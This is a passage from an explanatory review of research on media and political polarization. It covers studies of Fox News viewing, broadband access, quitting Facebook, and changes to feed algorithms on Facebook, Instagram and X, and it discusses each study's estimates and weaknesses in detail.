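Martin and Yurukoglu also express their result as the effect of an extra hour a week, which sounds far more dramatic. The calculation is:

0.3 points ÷ 2.5 minutes = 0.12 points per minute

0.12 points per minute × 60 minutes = 7.2 points per hour

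This assumes that every additional minute has the same effect, which cannot be true for long.

| Extra Fox viewing per week | Implied rise in the chance of voting Republican |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 0.3 points |
| 1 hour | 7.2 points |
| 14 hours | 100.8 points |

A devoted viewer could realistically watch fourteen hours, but no one's chance of voting Republican can rise by more than 100 percentage points. The effect of additional viewing must therefore shrink at some point, and differences of a few minutes in average viewing provide little evidence of where that point is.

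The 2.5 minutes is an average. Everybody might watch slightly more, or one person in 24 might watch an extra hour, in which case 7.2 points would fairly describe the effect on that person. But people whose viewing depends on Fox's channel number probably have weaker political attachments than people who would look for Fox on any channel, as Martin and Yurukoglu suspect. If so, the estimate is too high for committed viewers.

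The estimate also reflects years of exposure. Since channel positions barely changed from one year to the next, a difference of 2.5 minutes a week could add up to more than 20 hours over a decade. An extra hour a week during a single campaign might have a much smaller effect.

Even without these problems, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.248 points per minute, or 0.3 to 14.9 points per hour. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only zip codes in the same county, the interval included zero. The evidence that Fox moved some votes is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the size of the hourly effect.

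### The country without Fox

To estimate the channel's total effect, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model of imaginary voters, each with a position on a left–right scale. Voters are more likely to watch a channel close to their own views, and watching then pulls them closer to it. For someone who watches a single channel, and leaving out random changes of mind, the rule for each year is:

new position = (old position + 0.052 × *h* × channel's position) ÷ (1 + 0.052 × *h*)

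Here *h* is hours watched per week. A person who watches one hour a week moves about 5% of the way towards the channel in a year, while a person who watches 14 hours moves about 42% of the way, which is far less than 14 times as much. The model therefore avoids the impossible numbers that simple scaling produces.

In a simulation, Martin and Yurukoglu removed Fox News from cable television. This lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's viewership roughly doubled over the period and its coverage moved to the right.

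The 2008 figure needs a lot of caution because it extrapolates far beyond the change that Martin and Yurukoglu could observe, which was 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. Average viewing was around an hour a week, so removing Fox is a change about 24 times as large. Multiplying the observed effect by 24 would give about 7 points, close to the model's estimate. The model relies on an assumed formula for how people change their minds, and another plausible formula could give a different total.

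The result is also surprising. John McCain won about 46% of the two-party vote in 2008. The model implies that without Fox he would have won about 40%, not far above Barry Goldwater's share in his landslide loss in 1964. Another reason for caution is the model's persuasion rate for 2000, which implies that Fox converted 58% of the viewers who began as Democrats, about twice the top of DellaVigna and Kaplan's range.

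The calculation also assumes that no similar channel would have taken Fox's place. *Gauging the role of Fox News in our electoral divide* (Brookings, 2017) calls this "perhaps an unlikely counterfactual". By 1996 Rush Limbaugh had already shown that conservative talk could draw a large audience. If Rupert Murdoch had not started a channel for that audience, someone else might well have done so, and some viewers would have listened to talk radio instead. The estimates are better read as the effect of conservative cable news than as the effect of one company's decision to enter the market.

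### Later elections and views on policy

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, applied the channel-position method to elections from 1998 to 2020. They compared counties in the same state, adjusting for population characteristics and the 1996 vote. In presidential elections, they found that channel position had little effect in 2000 or 2004. In later elections, a position one standard deviation better raised the Republican share by 0.37 points in 2008, about 0.5 in 2012, and about 0.6 in 2016 and 2020. The 2008 estimate is not statistically significant, but it matches Martin and Yurukoglu's fairly well. The weak result for 2004 is harder to reconcile with their estimate of a 3.59-point total effect that year.

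These numbers come from comparing places where Fox News was somewhat easier or harder to find. Nearly all of those places had the channel, so the numbers don't measure its total effect.

Fox also helped Republicans in elections that it hardly covered. In recent cycles the effect was about 0.5 to 0.75 points in Senate races and 0.6 in races for governor, with larger but noisier estimates for the House. This suggests that Fox changed how people felt about the parties, since a national channel gives little coverage to most candidates for governor. Surveys of about 661,000 people fit that explanation. A better channel position increased the share calling themselves Republicans by about 0.75 points from 2006 onwards. Respondents' policy views shifted by only about 0.01 standard deviations, and most of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the published version, *From viewers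 to voters* (2024), Ash and colleagues conclude that Fox moved both ideology and party identity to the right.

Effects on policy views may be easier to see one issue at a time. In *Media Slant and Public Policy Views*, Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to classify prime-time segments about climate change, immigration, gun control and abortion. The share of segments taking a left-leaning position was 37 to 54 percentage points higher on MSNBC than on Fox, depending on the issue. They compared Fox's position in the channel lineup with answers to eight survey questions. Where Fox's position was one standard deviation better, support was 0.65 points lower for giving legal status to some illegal immigrants, 1.5 points lower for banning assault rifles, and 1.6 points lower for always allowing abortion. Only the question on border patrols showed no clear effect.

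Djourelova and colleagues compared people with the same party and general ideology, so these differences do not simply reflect Fox areas having more Republicans. But if Fox changes which party people identify with, as Ash and colleagues found, then holding party constant leaves out some of its influence. The evidence of an effect is weaker for MSNBC. A better channel position for MSNBC was associated with more left-leaning answers, but the effect was statistically significant on only three of the eight questions. Martin and Yurukoglu likewise could not rule out that MSNBC had no effect on votes.

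### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The rest kept their usual habits. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 92% of the participants considered themselves Republicans and that participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week on average. The paid group took regular quizzes to check whether they were watching CNN, and they averaged 5.8 hours of it a week in September.

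During the 30-day experiment, the switchers learned new information and their attitudes became more moderate, as Broockman and Kalla (2025) report in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They attribute much of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. So a viewer can be willing to criticize a politician but never hear the relevant story.

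This is good evidence that even loyal viewers respond to what they watch. It is less clear which channel was responsible, since participants saw more of CNN's coverage and less of Fox's. Very few committed Fox viewers would watch six hours of CNN a week without being paid, so the experiment does not suggest that the audience would moderate on its own.

### Persuasion can narrow the gap between the parties

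As with talk radio, a shift to the right need not widen the gap between the parties. Suppose Democrats average −10 on an ideological scale and Republicans +10, a gap of 20. If a conservative channel moves only Republicans 2 points to the right, the gap grows to 22. If it moves only Democrats 2 points to the right, the gap shrinks to 18. In both cases the channel has persuaded people and helped Republicans.

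In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, Fox is more persuasive to people who disagree with it. Watching Fox for an extra three minutes a week in 2008 raised the chance of voting Republican by 1.03 percentage points for a typical Democrat and 0.45 points for a typical Republican, who was likely to vote that way anyway. Fox still polarizes the simulated population, because conservatives watch more of it and liberals watch other channels. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed viewers' preference for like-minded news from the model, the population moved right but did not split into two camps.

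With that preference included, polarization rose by about 2.5% over ten simulated years. Martin and Yurukoglu compare this with the trend in a long-running national survey. They say in one place that cable news can account for all of the survey's increase, and in another that it can account for about two-thirds. The survey's increase was so small that its confidence interval included zero. Polarization among the simulated voters would have had to rise by nearly 60% to match the House of Representatives. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the public's increase was "fairly modest".

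Data could settle whether Fox mainly moves Republicans or Democrats, but Ash and colleagues, in a passage quoted by PsyPost, leave the question of which voters it influences to future work. The national pattern does not fit a simple Fox explanation well. Young and colleagues found that the left-leaning cluster of Americans moved left while the right-leaning one hardly moved, which a conservative channel that persuades its viewers should not directly produce. The right-leaning cluster might also have moved left without Fox, which would make Fox a cause of the widening gap, but this again depends on a counterfactual that nobody has observed.

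The evidence linking Fox to partisan hostility is weaker still. Martin and Yurukoglu explicitly leave affective polarization out of their model, and the other channel-position studies here measure votes, donations, party identification and policy views. Evidence that Fox changes votes doesn't establish that it makes viewers angrier at the other party, though it may well do so.

### A small audience with influence

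Some political scientists doubt that partisan television could have polarized the public, because they think it mostly reaches people who have already made up their minds. Markus Prior argued in a 2013 review that one-sided news reaches mostly a small group of highly engaged people, and that there was no firm evidence that it had made ordinary Americans more partisan. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson argued that laboratory studies exaggerate its influence by making everyone watch. When they let participants change the channel, many of those the news might have affected chose entertainment instead.

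Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, dispute the size and commitment of this audience. They combined viewing records with survey and administrative data and found that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up more than half of the channels' audiences. Their explanation is that people get into the habit of watching a channel for nonpolitical reasons.

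Even a very large effect on one in seven people would move the national average only slightly. If partisan television widened these viewers' thermometer gap by 10 points, the national average would rise by 1.4 points, while Tyler and Iyengar's corrected estimate of the actual rise is about 19 points. Direct exposure can therefore explain only a small part of the trend. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) cites research showing that partisan news can also influence people who never watch it, through their conversations with viewers.

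The small, engaged audience that Prior describes could matter more through the candidates it chooses in primaries. Broockman and Kalla found that roughly a quarter of Republican primary voters watch more than eight hours of Fox News a month. In a safe Republican district, the primary winner will almost certainly go to Congress and represent everyone in the district, including people who don't watch cable news.

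Li and Martin used Fox News's channel positions to estimate its effect on the Tea Party, a conservative movement that challenged the Republican leadership after Barack Obama took office in 2009. Fox had no detectable effect on attendance at the movement's first national rallies, in April 2009. By the 2010 elections, a channel position one standard deviation better increased donations to Tea Party candidates by 11.3%, with no clear effect on donations to other Republicans. It also raised Tea Party candidates' share of the primary vote by 2.03 percentage points, several times the effect that Ash and colleagues found in presidential elections.

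A larger effect in primaries makes sense because most people in a general election vote for their party whatever they see on television. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party and many are unknown, so favourable coverage can sway voters. Li and Martin found no effect on turnout, which suggests that Fox changed the choices of people who already voted in Republican primaries, the committed viewers who sceptics think cannot be persuaded.

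This is evidence about elite polarization, since the Tea Party moved Republicans in Congress to the right. Ash and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which Fox shifted congressional voting to the right. Ash and Galletta (2023) found in *How Cable News Reshaped Local Government* that exposure to Fox led local governments to tax and spend less, partly because it helped Republicans win and changed what candidates campaigned on.

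It is still uncertain how much of the Republican Party's move to the right this explains. Li and Martin estimate the effect of making Fox somewhat easier to find, and do not count how many nominations would have gone the other way without it. They contrast the Tea Party with Occupy Wall Street, a left-wing protest movement that had much less influence on its party. Occupy's leaders got no airtime on any of the three channels in their transcripts. But the movements differed in other ways. The Tea Party had candidates on the ballot in 2010, and sympathetic coverage helps a movement much more when people can vote for its candidates.

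## Internet access and quitting Facebook

The internet reached far more people than talk radio or partisan cable did, so even a small effect on each user could have moved the national average. By 2012, about 80% of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with fewer than 20% of those aged 75 and over. If social media were the main cause of polarization, young adults should have polarized fastest.

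### Older Americans polarized faster

*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) tested this prediction with the ANES surveys. Its index combined nine measures of polarization, including the thermometer gap, how consistently liberal or conservative people's policy answers were, and how many people voted for the same party for president and the House. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over but by only 0.05 among those under 40. Eight of the nine measures rose more among the old.

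They later extended the data to 2016, dropped one measure and started the older group at 65. In a summary for the Cato Institute (2017), they report that the index rose twice as much among the old as among the young. The earlier figures imply a ratio of more than seven to one, so the ratio depends heavily on which ages and years they compare.

The age comparison is a better test of social media than of the internet as a whole. If the internet drives polarization, the groups whose internet use grew most should have polarized most, whatever level they started from. Boxell and colleagues show that internet access grew by similar amounts among young and old until 2008, then grew faster among the old. Rapid polarization among the old is therefore weak evidence against the internet as a cause, but stronger evidence against social media, which few people over 75 had started using by 2012.

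The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), partly addresses this problem by relating each age group's polarization to its internet use over time. Rising internet use accounted for at most 17% of the increase in polarization. But the model also includes a time trend, which would absorb any effect that reached all age groups equally. Young people who became more partisan online might have influenced their older relatives, or made politicians and television channels more extreme. The three economists accept this possibility but argue that such spillovers would have to be very large compared with the direct effect.

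Averaging the measures also hides some differences between them. Reviewers at the Polarization Research Lab point out that same-party voting and issue consistency rose more among people whose characteristics predicted high internet use, which is the reverse of the overall result.

### Broadband made partisans more hostile

In *The Hostile Audience*, Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar (2017) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used state right-of-way laws as an instrument for internet access, scoring how loosely each state regulated cable-laying. They combined these scores with counts of broadband providers in each county and about 115,000 survey responses from the 2004 and 2008 campaigns. They measured hostility by how much better people rated their own party's presidential candidate than the other party's.

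States with looser laws had more broadband providers, and their partisans were more hostile. Lelkes and colleagues estimate that if every state had adopted the loosest laws, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale runs from a 100-point preference for the other side's candidate (0) to a 100-point preference for one's own (1), so a rise of 0.02 equals a 4-point increase in the thermometer gap.

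Their estimates also imply a sizeable effect from the spread of broadband. The number of providers in the average county rose by 32% between 2000 and 2004 and by 64% between 2004 and 2008. Hostility rose by 0.032 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of providers, so the implied increase in thermometer points is:

0.032 × (ln 1.32 + ln 1.64) × 200 ≈ 5 points

After 2000, the thermometer gap between the parties grew by an average of about 7 points every eight years. Taken literally, the broadband estimate could explain most of that growth. But its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1 point to about 9, and it measures feelings about candidates rather than parties. Lelkes and colleagues found an effect roughly half to two-thirds as large when they used terrain as the instrument, because cables cost more to lay on steep ground.

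The laws had no clear relation to a state's ideology, income or education. Lelkes and colleagues also checked whether states with looser laws were already more hostile in 2000, before most people had broadband. They found no statistically significant relationship, but the estimate was 0.005, larger than the 0.003 in the later surveys. If both numbers use the same scale, some or all of the difference between states may have existed before broadband.

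Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar think broadband increased hostility by exposing people to more partisan news. In browsing data from 2004, people with broadband viewed about twice as much of it as people with dial-up. But this comparison doesn't use an instrumental variable, and people who were keen on political news may have been more willing to pay for a faster connection.

### How both findings can be right

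Broadband can make people more hostile without being the main reason hostility rose. Suppose other causes widen the thermometer gap by 15 points among the old and 5 among the young, while using the internet adds 4 points for each user. If a fifth of the old and four-fifths of the young go online, the gap grows by 15.8 points among the old and 8.2 among the young. The old polarize faster even though the internet makes every user more hostile.

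The methods also differ in whether they capture spillovers. Lelkes and colleagues compared places, so their estimate includes any effect that people with broadband had on neighbours without it. Comparing age groups misses this effect, because old and young people live in the same places.

Lelkes and colleagues think broadband was not the only cause of rising hostility, and perhaps not the main one, because hostility began rising at least two decades before internet use became widespread. Their surveys ended in 2008, so they are weak evidence about Facebook's effects in the following decade.

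### Paying people to quit

Researchers can test a platform's effects more directly by paying a random group of users to leave it. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two co-authors did this with Facebook before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger version, conducted with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms but had no power to block the results. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

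The table gives the effects of quitting in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. Negative numbers mean quitting reduced polarization. Hostility is towards the other party in the American experiments and towards other ethnic groups in the Bosnian one.

| Experiment | Participants | Time off | Hostility | Issue polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2018, Facebook | 2,897 | 1 month | −0.06, not significant | −0.10, significant |
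| US 2020, Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | No significant effect (within ±0.04) |
| US 2020, Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) | No significant effect (within ±0.04) |
| Bosnia 2019, Facebook | 353 | 1 week | +0.24 (0.03 to 0.45) | Not measured |

The 2020 experiment randomly assigned people to receive $150 for quitting for six weeks or $25 for quitting for only the first week. The one-week group was the control, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. Some people logged back in, but the six-week group's daily use was about 83% lower than the control group's. The estimates adjust for this, so they are effects of quitting completely rather than intention-to-treat effects.

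The interval for Facebook's effect on hostility only just reaches zero. Allcott and colleagues don't count the effect as statistically significant, because they tested many outcomes and a few would look significant by chance. But the Instagram estimate is almost identical. If the two platforms have the same effect, averaging the results gives −0.03, with an interval of roughly −0.05 to −0.01, so a small reduction in hostility seems more likely than none.

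For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, quitting Facebook for five weeks would undo about a year and a half of growth. That is a fair amount for five weeks, but the experiment provides no evidence that the effect would keep growing if people stayed away longer.

The 2018 reduction in issue polarization did not recur. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear so much about politics during a presidential campaign that leaving one platform makes less difference. The two experiments also asked about different issues. The 2018 sample was much smaller, so its estimate was less precise and could have been too high by chance.

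People who left Facebook in 2020 also became about 0.1 standard deviations worse at distinguishing real news events from invented ones, though they may have become slightly better at recognizing false stories in circulation. They took part in politics less, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's exposure to both news and misinformation.

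The participants were unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 0.2% of them ended up in the main sample. Weighting made the sample resemble Facebook's users in party, race and education, but the sample still lacked people who would refuse to give up Facebook for $150, and the platform may affect them most. The experiment also can't measure what would happen if everyone quit, and researchers disagree about how much this limitation matters.

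### When leaving Facebook made attitudes worse

Asimovic and colleagues compared people who quit Facebook with people who stayed on it during a week in July 2019. They chose the week around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when discussion of the 1990s war intensifies. The people who quit became colder towards other ethnic groups than the people who stayed did, although the researchers had expected quitting to improve relations between the groups.

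Those who quit spent more time with friends and family, which may explain the result. In towns where nearly everyone belonged to the same ethnic group, they probably had less contact with other groups offline than on Facebook. Quitting worsened attitudes in these towns but had no detectable effect in more mixed ones. This explanation is plausible, but Asimovic and colleagues developed it after seeing their main result, and they used census data on towns as a stand-in for people's actual contacts.

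The result is also uncertain. After learning which group they were in, 35% of the people told to quit Facebook did not confirm in time that they would take part, compared with 25% of those told to keep using it. The researchers also removed people who reactivated their accounts and ignored a warning. The remaining groups looked similar, but they may have differed in unmeasured ways. The confidence interval includes both trivial and very large effects.

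*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the Bosnian experiment in Cyprus and did not find the same average effect. It found some evidence, in one sample, that the effect again depended on how mixed people's offline contacts were. The Bosnian experiment is better read as evidence that leaving social media can backfire in some places than as an estimate of its usual effect.

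Two experiments elsewhere found little effect on polarization. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024) reports that quitting Facebook in France had almost no effect on feelings towards political parties, ideological groups or people with an African immigrant background. The results were roughly 7 to 17 times more likely if quitting had no effect than under the alternative the researchers tested. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Deactivation Experiment* page describes a study in which Brazilians gave up multimedia on WhatsApp in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election. They remembered fewer false rumours, but their political polarization did not change significantly.

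### Why the wider literature looks more worrying

Most studies of digital media and polarization are correlational, and most link greater use to greater polarization. *The role of (social) media in political polarization*, a systematic review of 94 articles, concludes that media that match people's existing views consistently make them more polarized. But the studies it reviewed focused heavily on Twitter and Americans, and they defined and measured polarization in different ways.

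This conclusion is compatible with the small effects of quitting Facebook. Quitting removes like-minded political content, but it also removes opposing views, posts from distant acquaintances and a lot of nonpolitical content. A platform can contain polarizing material and still have a small overall effect compared with whatever people do instead.

Correlational studies have the same problem as comparisons between Fox viewers and everyone else, since hostile partisans may be more drawn to political arguments online. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (2024) partly avoids this problem by comparing the same people's feelings when they had and had not used Twitter. Affective polarization was 0.03 standard deviations higher after use, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06. Even this small difference may not be an effect of Twitter, because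 a political scandal could both make people angrier and send them to Twitter.

Experiments could understate Facebook's effect because they are short. They measure what happens after a few weeks away, while a survey of Facebook users captures the result of years on the platform. If someone learned to distrust Republicans over ten years of using Facebook, five weeks without it might not restore much trust. The small effects of quitting are good evidence that hostility can persist without daily use of Facebook, but weaker evidence that Facebook did not help create it.

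### An experiment in 23 countries

Much of this evidence comes from the United States, and the Bosnian result suggests that the effects may differ elsewhere. A December 2025 working paper listed by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics describes a planned experiment in which people in 23 countries would reduce their social media use for two weeks. The researchers had already run pilots with 894 people in three countries and expected more than 8,000 participants in the full experiment. They plan to measure attitudes towards other groups, exposure to online hostility, knowledge of the news and well-being, and to test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

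If the researchers divide 8,000 people evenly between two groups, a simple comparison would estimate the average effect across countries to within about 0.04 standard deviations, nearly as precisely as the 2020 American experiment. But each country would have only about 350 participants, roughly as many as finished the Bosnian experiment, and its estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers would therefore barely be able to detect an effect as large as the Bosnian one in any single country.

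## Changing the feed on Facebook, Instagram and X

Many critics specifically blame the feed algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Quitting a platform removes everything on it at once, but researchers can also change just the algorithm for some people who keep using the platform.

### Why ranking might polarize

Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, comment or keep watching.

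Critics worry that feed algorithms create a feedback loop. A Democrat clicks on a post mocking Republicans, the algorithm predicts that she will like similar posts, and it shows her more of them. Hostile posts may also attract more attention in general. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite studies in which toxic or moralizing posts, and attacks on the other side, drew more engagement than other posts. If so, an algorithm designed only to keep people on the site would promote hostility without anyone intending it, and returning to a chronological feed should make users less hostile.

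### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds during the 2020 presidential election, from late September to late December. The rest kept the default algorithm. The experiment was part of the same collaboration between academics and Meta as the 2020 study of quitting Facebook. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran a parallel experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They kept the algorithm but demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics.

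Both experiments changed what people saw. The table's figures come from Nyhan and colleagues and from two summaries of the project, Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) and the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

| Share of posts seen on Facebook | Default feed | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources demoted |
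|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% |

Neither team found a significant effect on affective polarization, on how extreme people's views were, or on their other main measures of political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight main outcomes, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

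The chronological feed is a less clean test of the algorithm's effect because it changed several things at once. It nearly halved uncivil posts, but it also raised the amount of political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. If both uncivil and political posts make people more hostile, the drop in one and the rise in the other could have cancelled out. People also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook without the algorithm. It is also unclear whether the algorithm was creating echo chambers. According to *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a critique posted on the site solomonmg, the supplementary data of Guess and colleagues show that the algorithm reduced people's exposure to *political* posts from like-minded sources, compared with the chronological feed.

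Demoting like-minded sources tests the echo chamber theory more directly, but the change was smaller than it looks in percentage terms. The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. Only about 13.5% of posts in the project's Facebook sample were political, so the experiment removed perhaps seven like-minded political posts a day. Participants were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues add that most people get only a small part of their information from Facebook. They also note that they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it for ethical reasons. Increasing it might have had a larger effect.

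Other experiments in the project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feed. This cut the political news people saw by more than half and reduced their knowledge of the news, but did not significantly change polarization. Another, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on polarization. A third, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), showed users about 70% fewer posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

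Meta and some headlines presented the early results as evidence that algorithms do not harm democracy, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*. A misinformation researcher worries in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that platforms will use the newest result the same way. These experiments are strong evidence only that three months of these particular changes had little effect on the attitudes of people who had already been using Facebook for years.

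### Meta changed the algorithm during the study

The default feed was also unusual for much of the experiment, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that Guess and colleagues should have taken these changes into account because the changes altered the control group's feed. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from early November.

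This could change one of the experiment's findings considerably. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, the usual difference would be:

1 − (0.591 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 22%

That would be about half the reported gap. This correction is probably too large, since the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before the drop began, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

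Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and *Science* later published their response to the criticism. Bagchi and colleagues think that caveat is not enough, because readers could not know that the comparison had changed partway through the study. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had made the changes public but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but warned that Meta's role in setting the agenda limited the researchers' independence.

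The criticism weakens the finding on polarization less. Bagchi and colleagues measured exposure to untrustworthy news, not hostility, and the later experiment that removed most untrustworthy content did not change attitudes either. But the emergency measures may also have made the default feed less inflammatory than usual. If so, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a milder algorithm than the usual one, and their null result is weaker evidence about the usual algorithm.

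### Switching the algorithm on

Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had been using an algorithmic feed for years, so researchers could only test the effect of removing it. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers could test the effect of introducing one, because in 2023 users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they did not follow.

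For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American X users in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who started, 4,965 completed the final survey, and 85% of those said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

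Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off for people who already had it had no detectable effect. The table shows the percentage giving a more conservative answer in each of the four groups. The first row averages the policy priorities that people chose.

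| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

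Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed gave different answers from the other groups. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed answered roughly the same way as people who had used it all along, and people who had switched away from it kept giving those answers. This is what one would expect if the algorithm shifts people's views once and the change then lasts.

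Sample size alone does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off. That comparison had 3,759 people, three times as many as the comparison for switching on. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, and its reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been close to −0.12.

### Why switching it off changed so little

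Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. They recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each feed and used a language model to classify them. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

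People who switched to the algorithm then began following some of the conservative activists it had shown them. If they had gone back to the chronological feed at the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off did not unfollow the accounts they had found through it, so their feeds still reflected much of its influence.

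An experiment that removes an algorithm can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views when they first encountered it. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare this to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week and finding that they still speak the language they learned.

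The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in views. Only 556 people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and far fewer supplied the contents of their feeds. People who chose the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't exclude a difference in personality that makes these people react more strongly to the algorithm.

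It is also unclear whether the same thing happened on Facebook, because nobody has published a comparable experiment in which users switch the algorithm on. Nyhan and colleagues describe feeds as mostly limited to accounts that people already follow, which would give an algorithm fewer chances to introduce them to new activists. They also found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, though even the newest users in their study had probably had the algorithm from the start.

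The asymmetry is a good reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that algorithms are harmless. But it does not show that X's algorithm makes people hostile, because switching it on or off did not change affective polarization. Both estimates were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero, on an index that combined affective polarization with party identification. If the algorithm quickly made new users more hostile and the hostility lasted, hostility should have risen among users who had it switched on.

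The algorithm may still have widened the gap between the parties on policy, because the shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test this reliably.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one thing about the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties.

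The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for a week, and in the other it moved more of them up. People who saw fewer hostile posts became more than 2 points warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more became more than 2 points colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the national trend.

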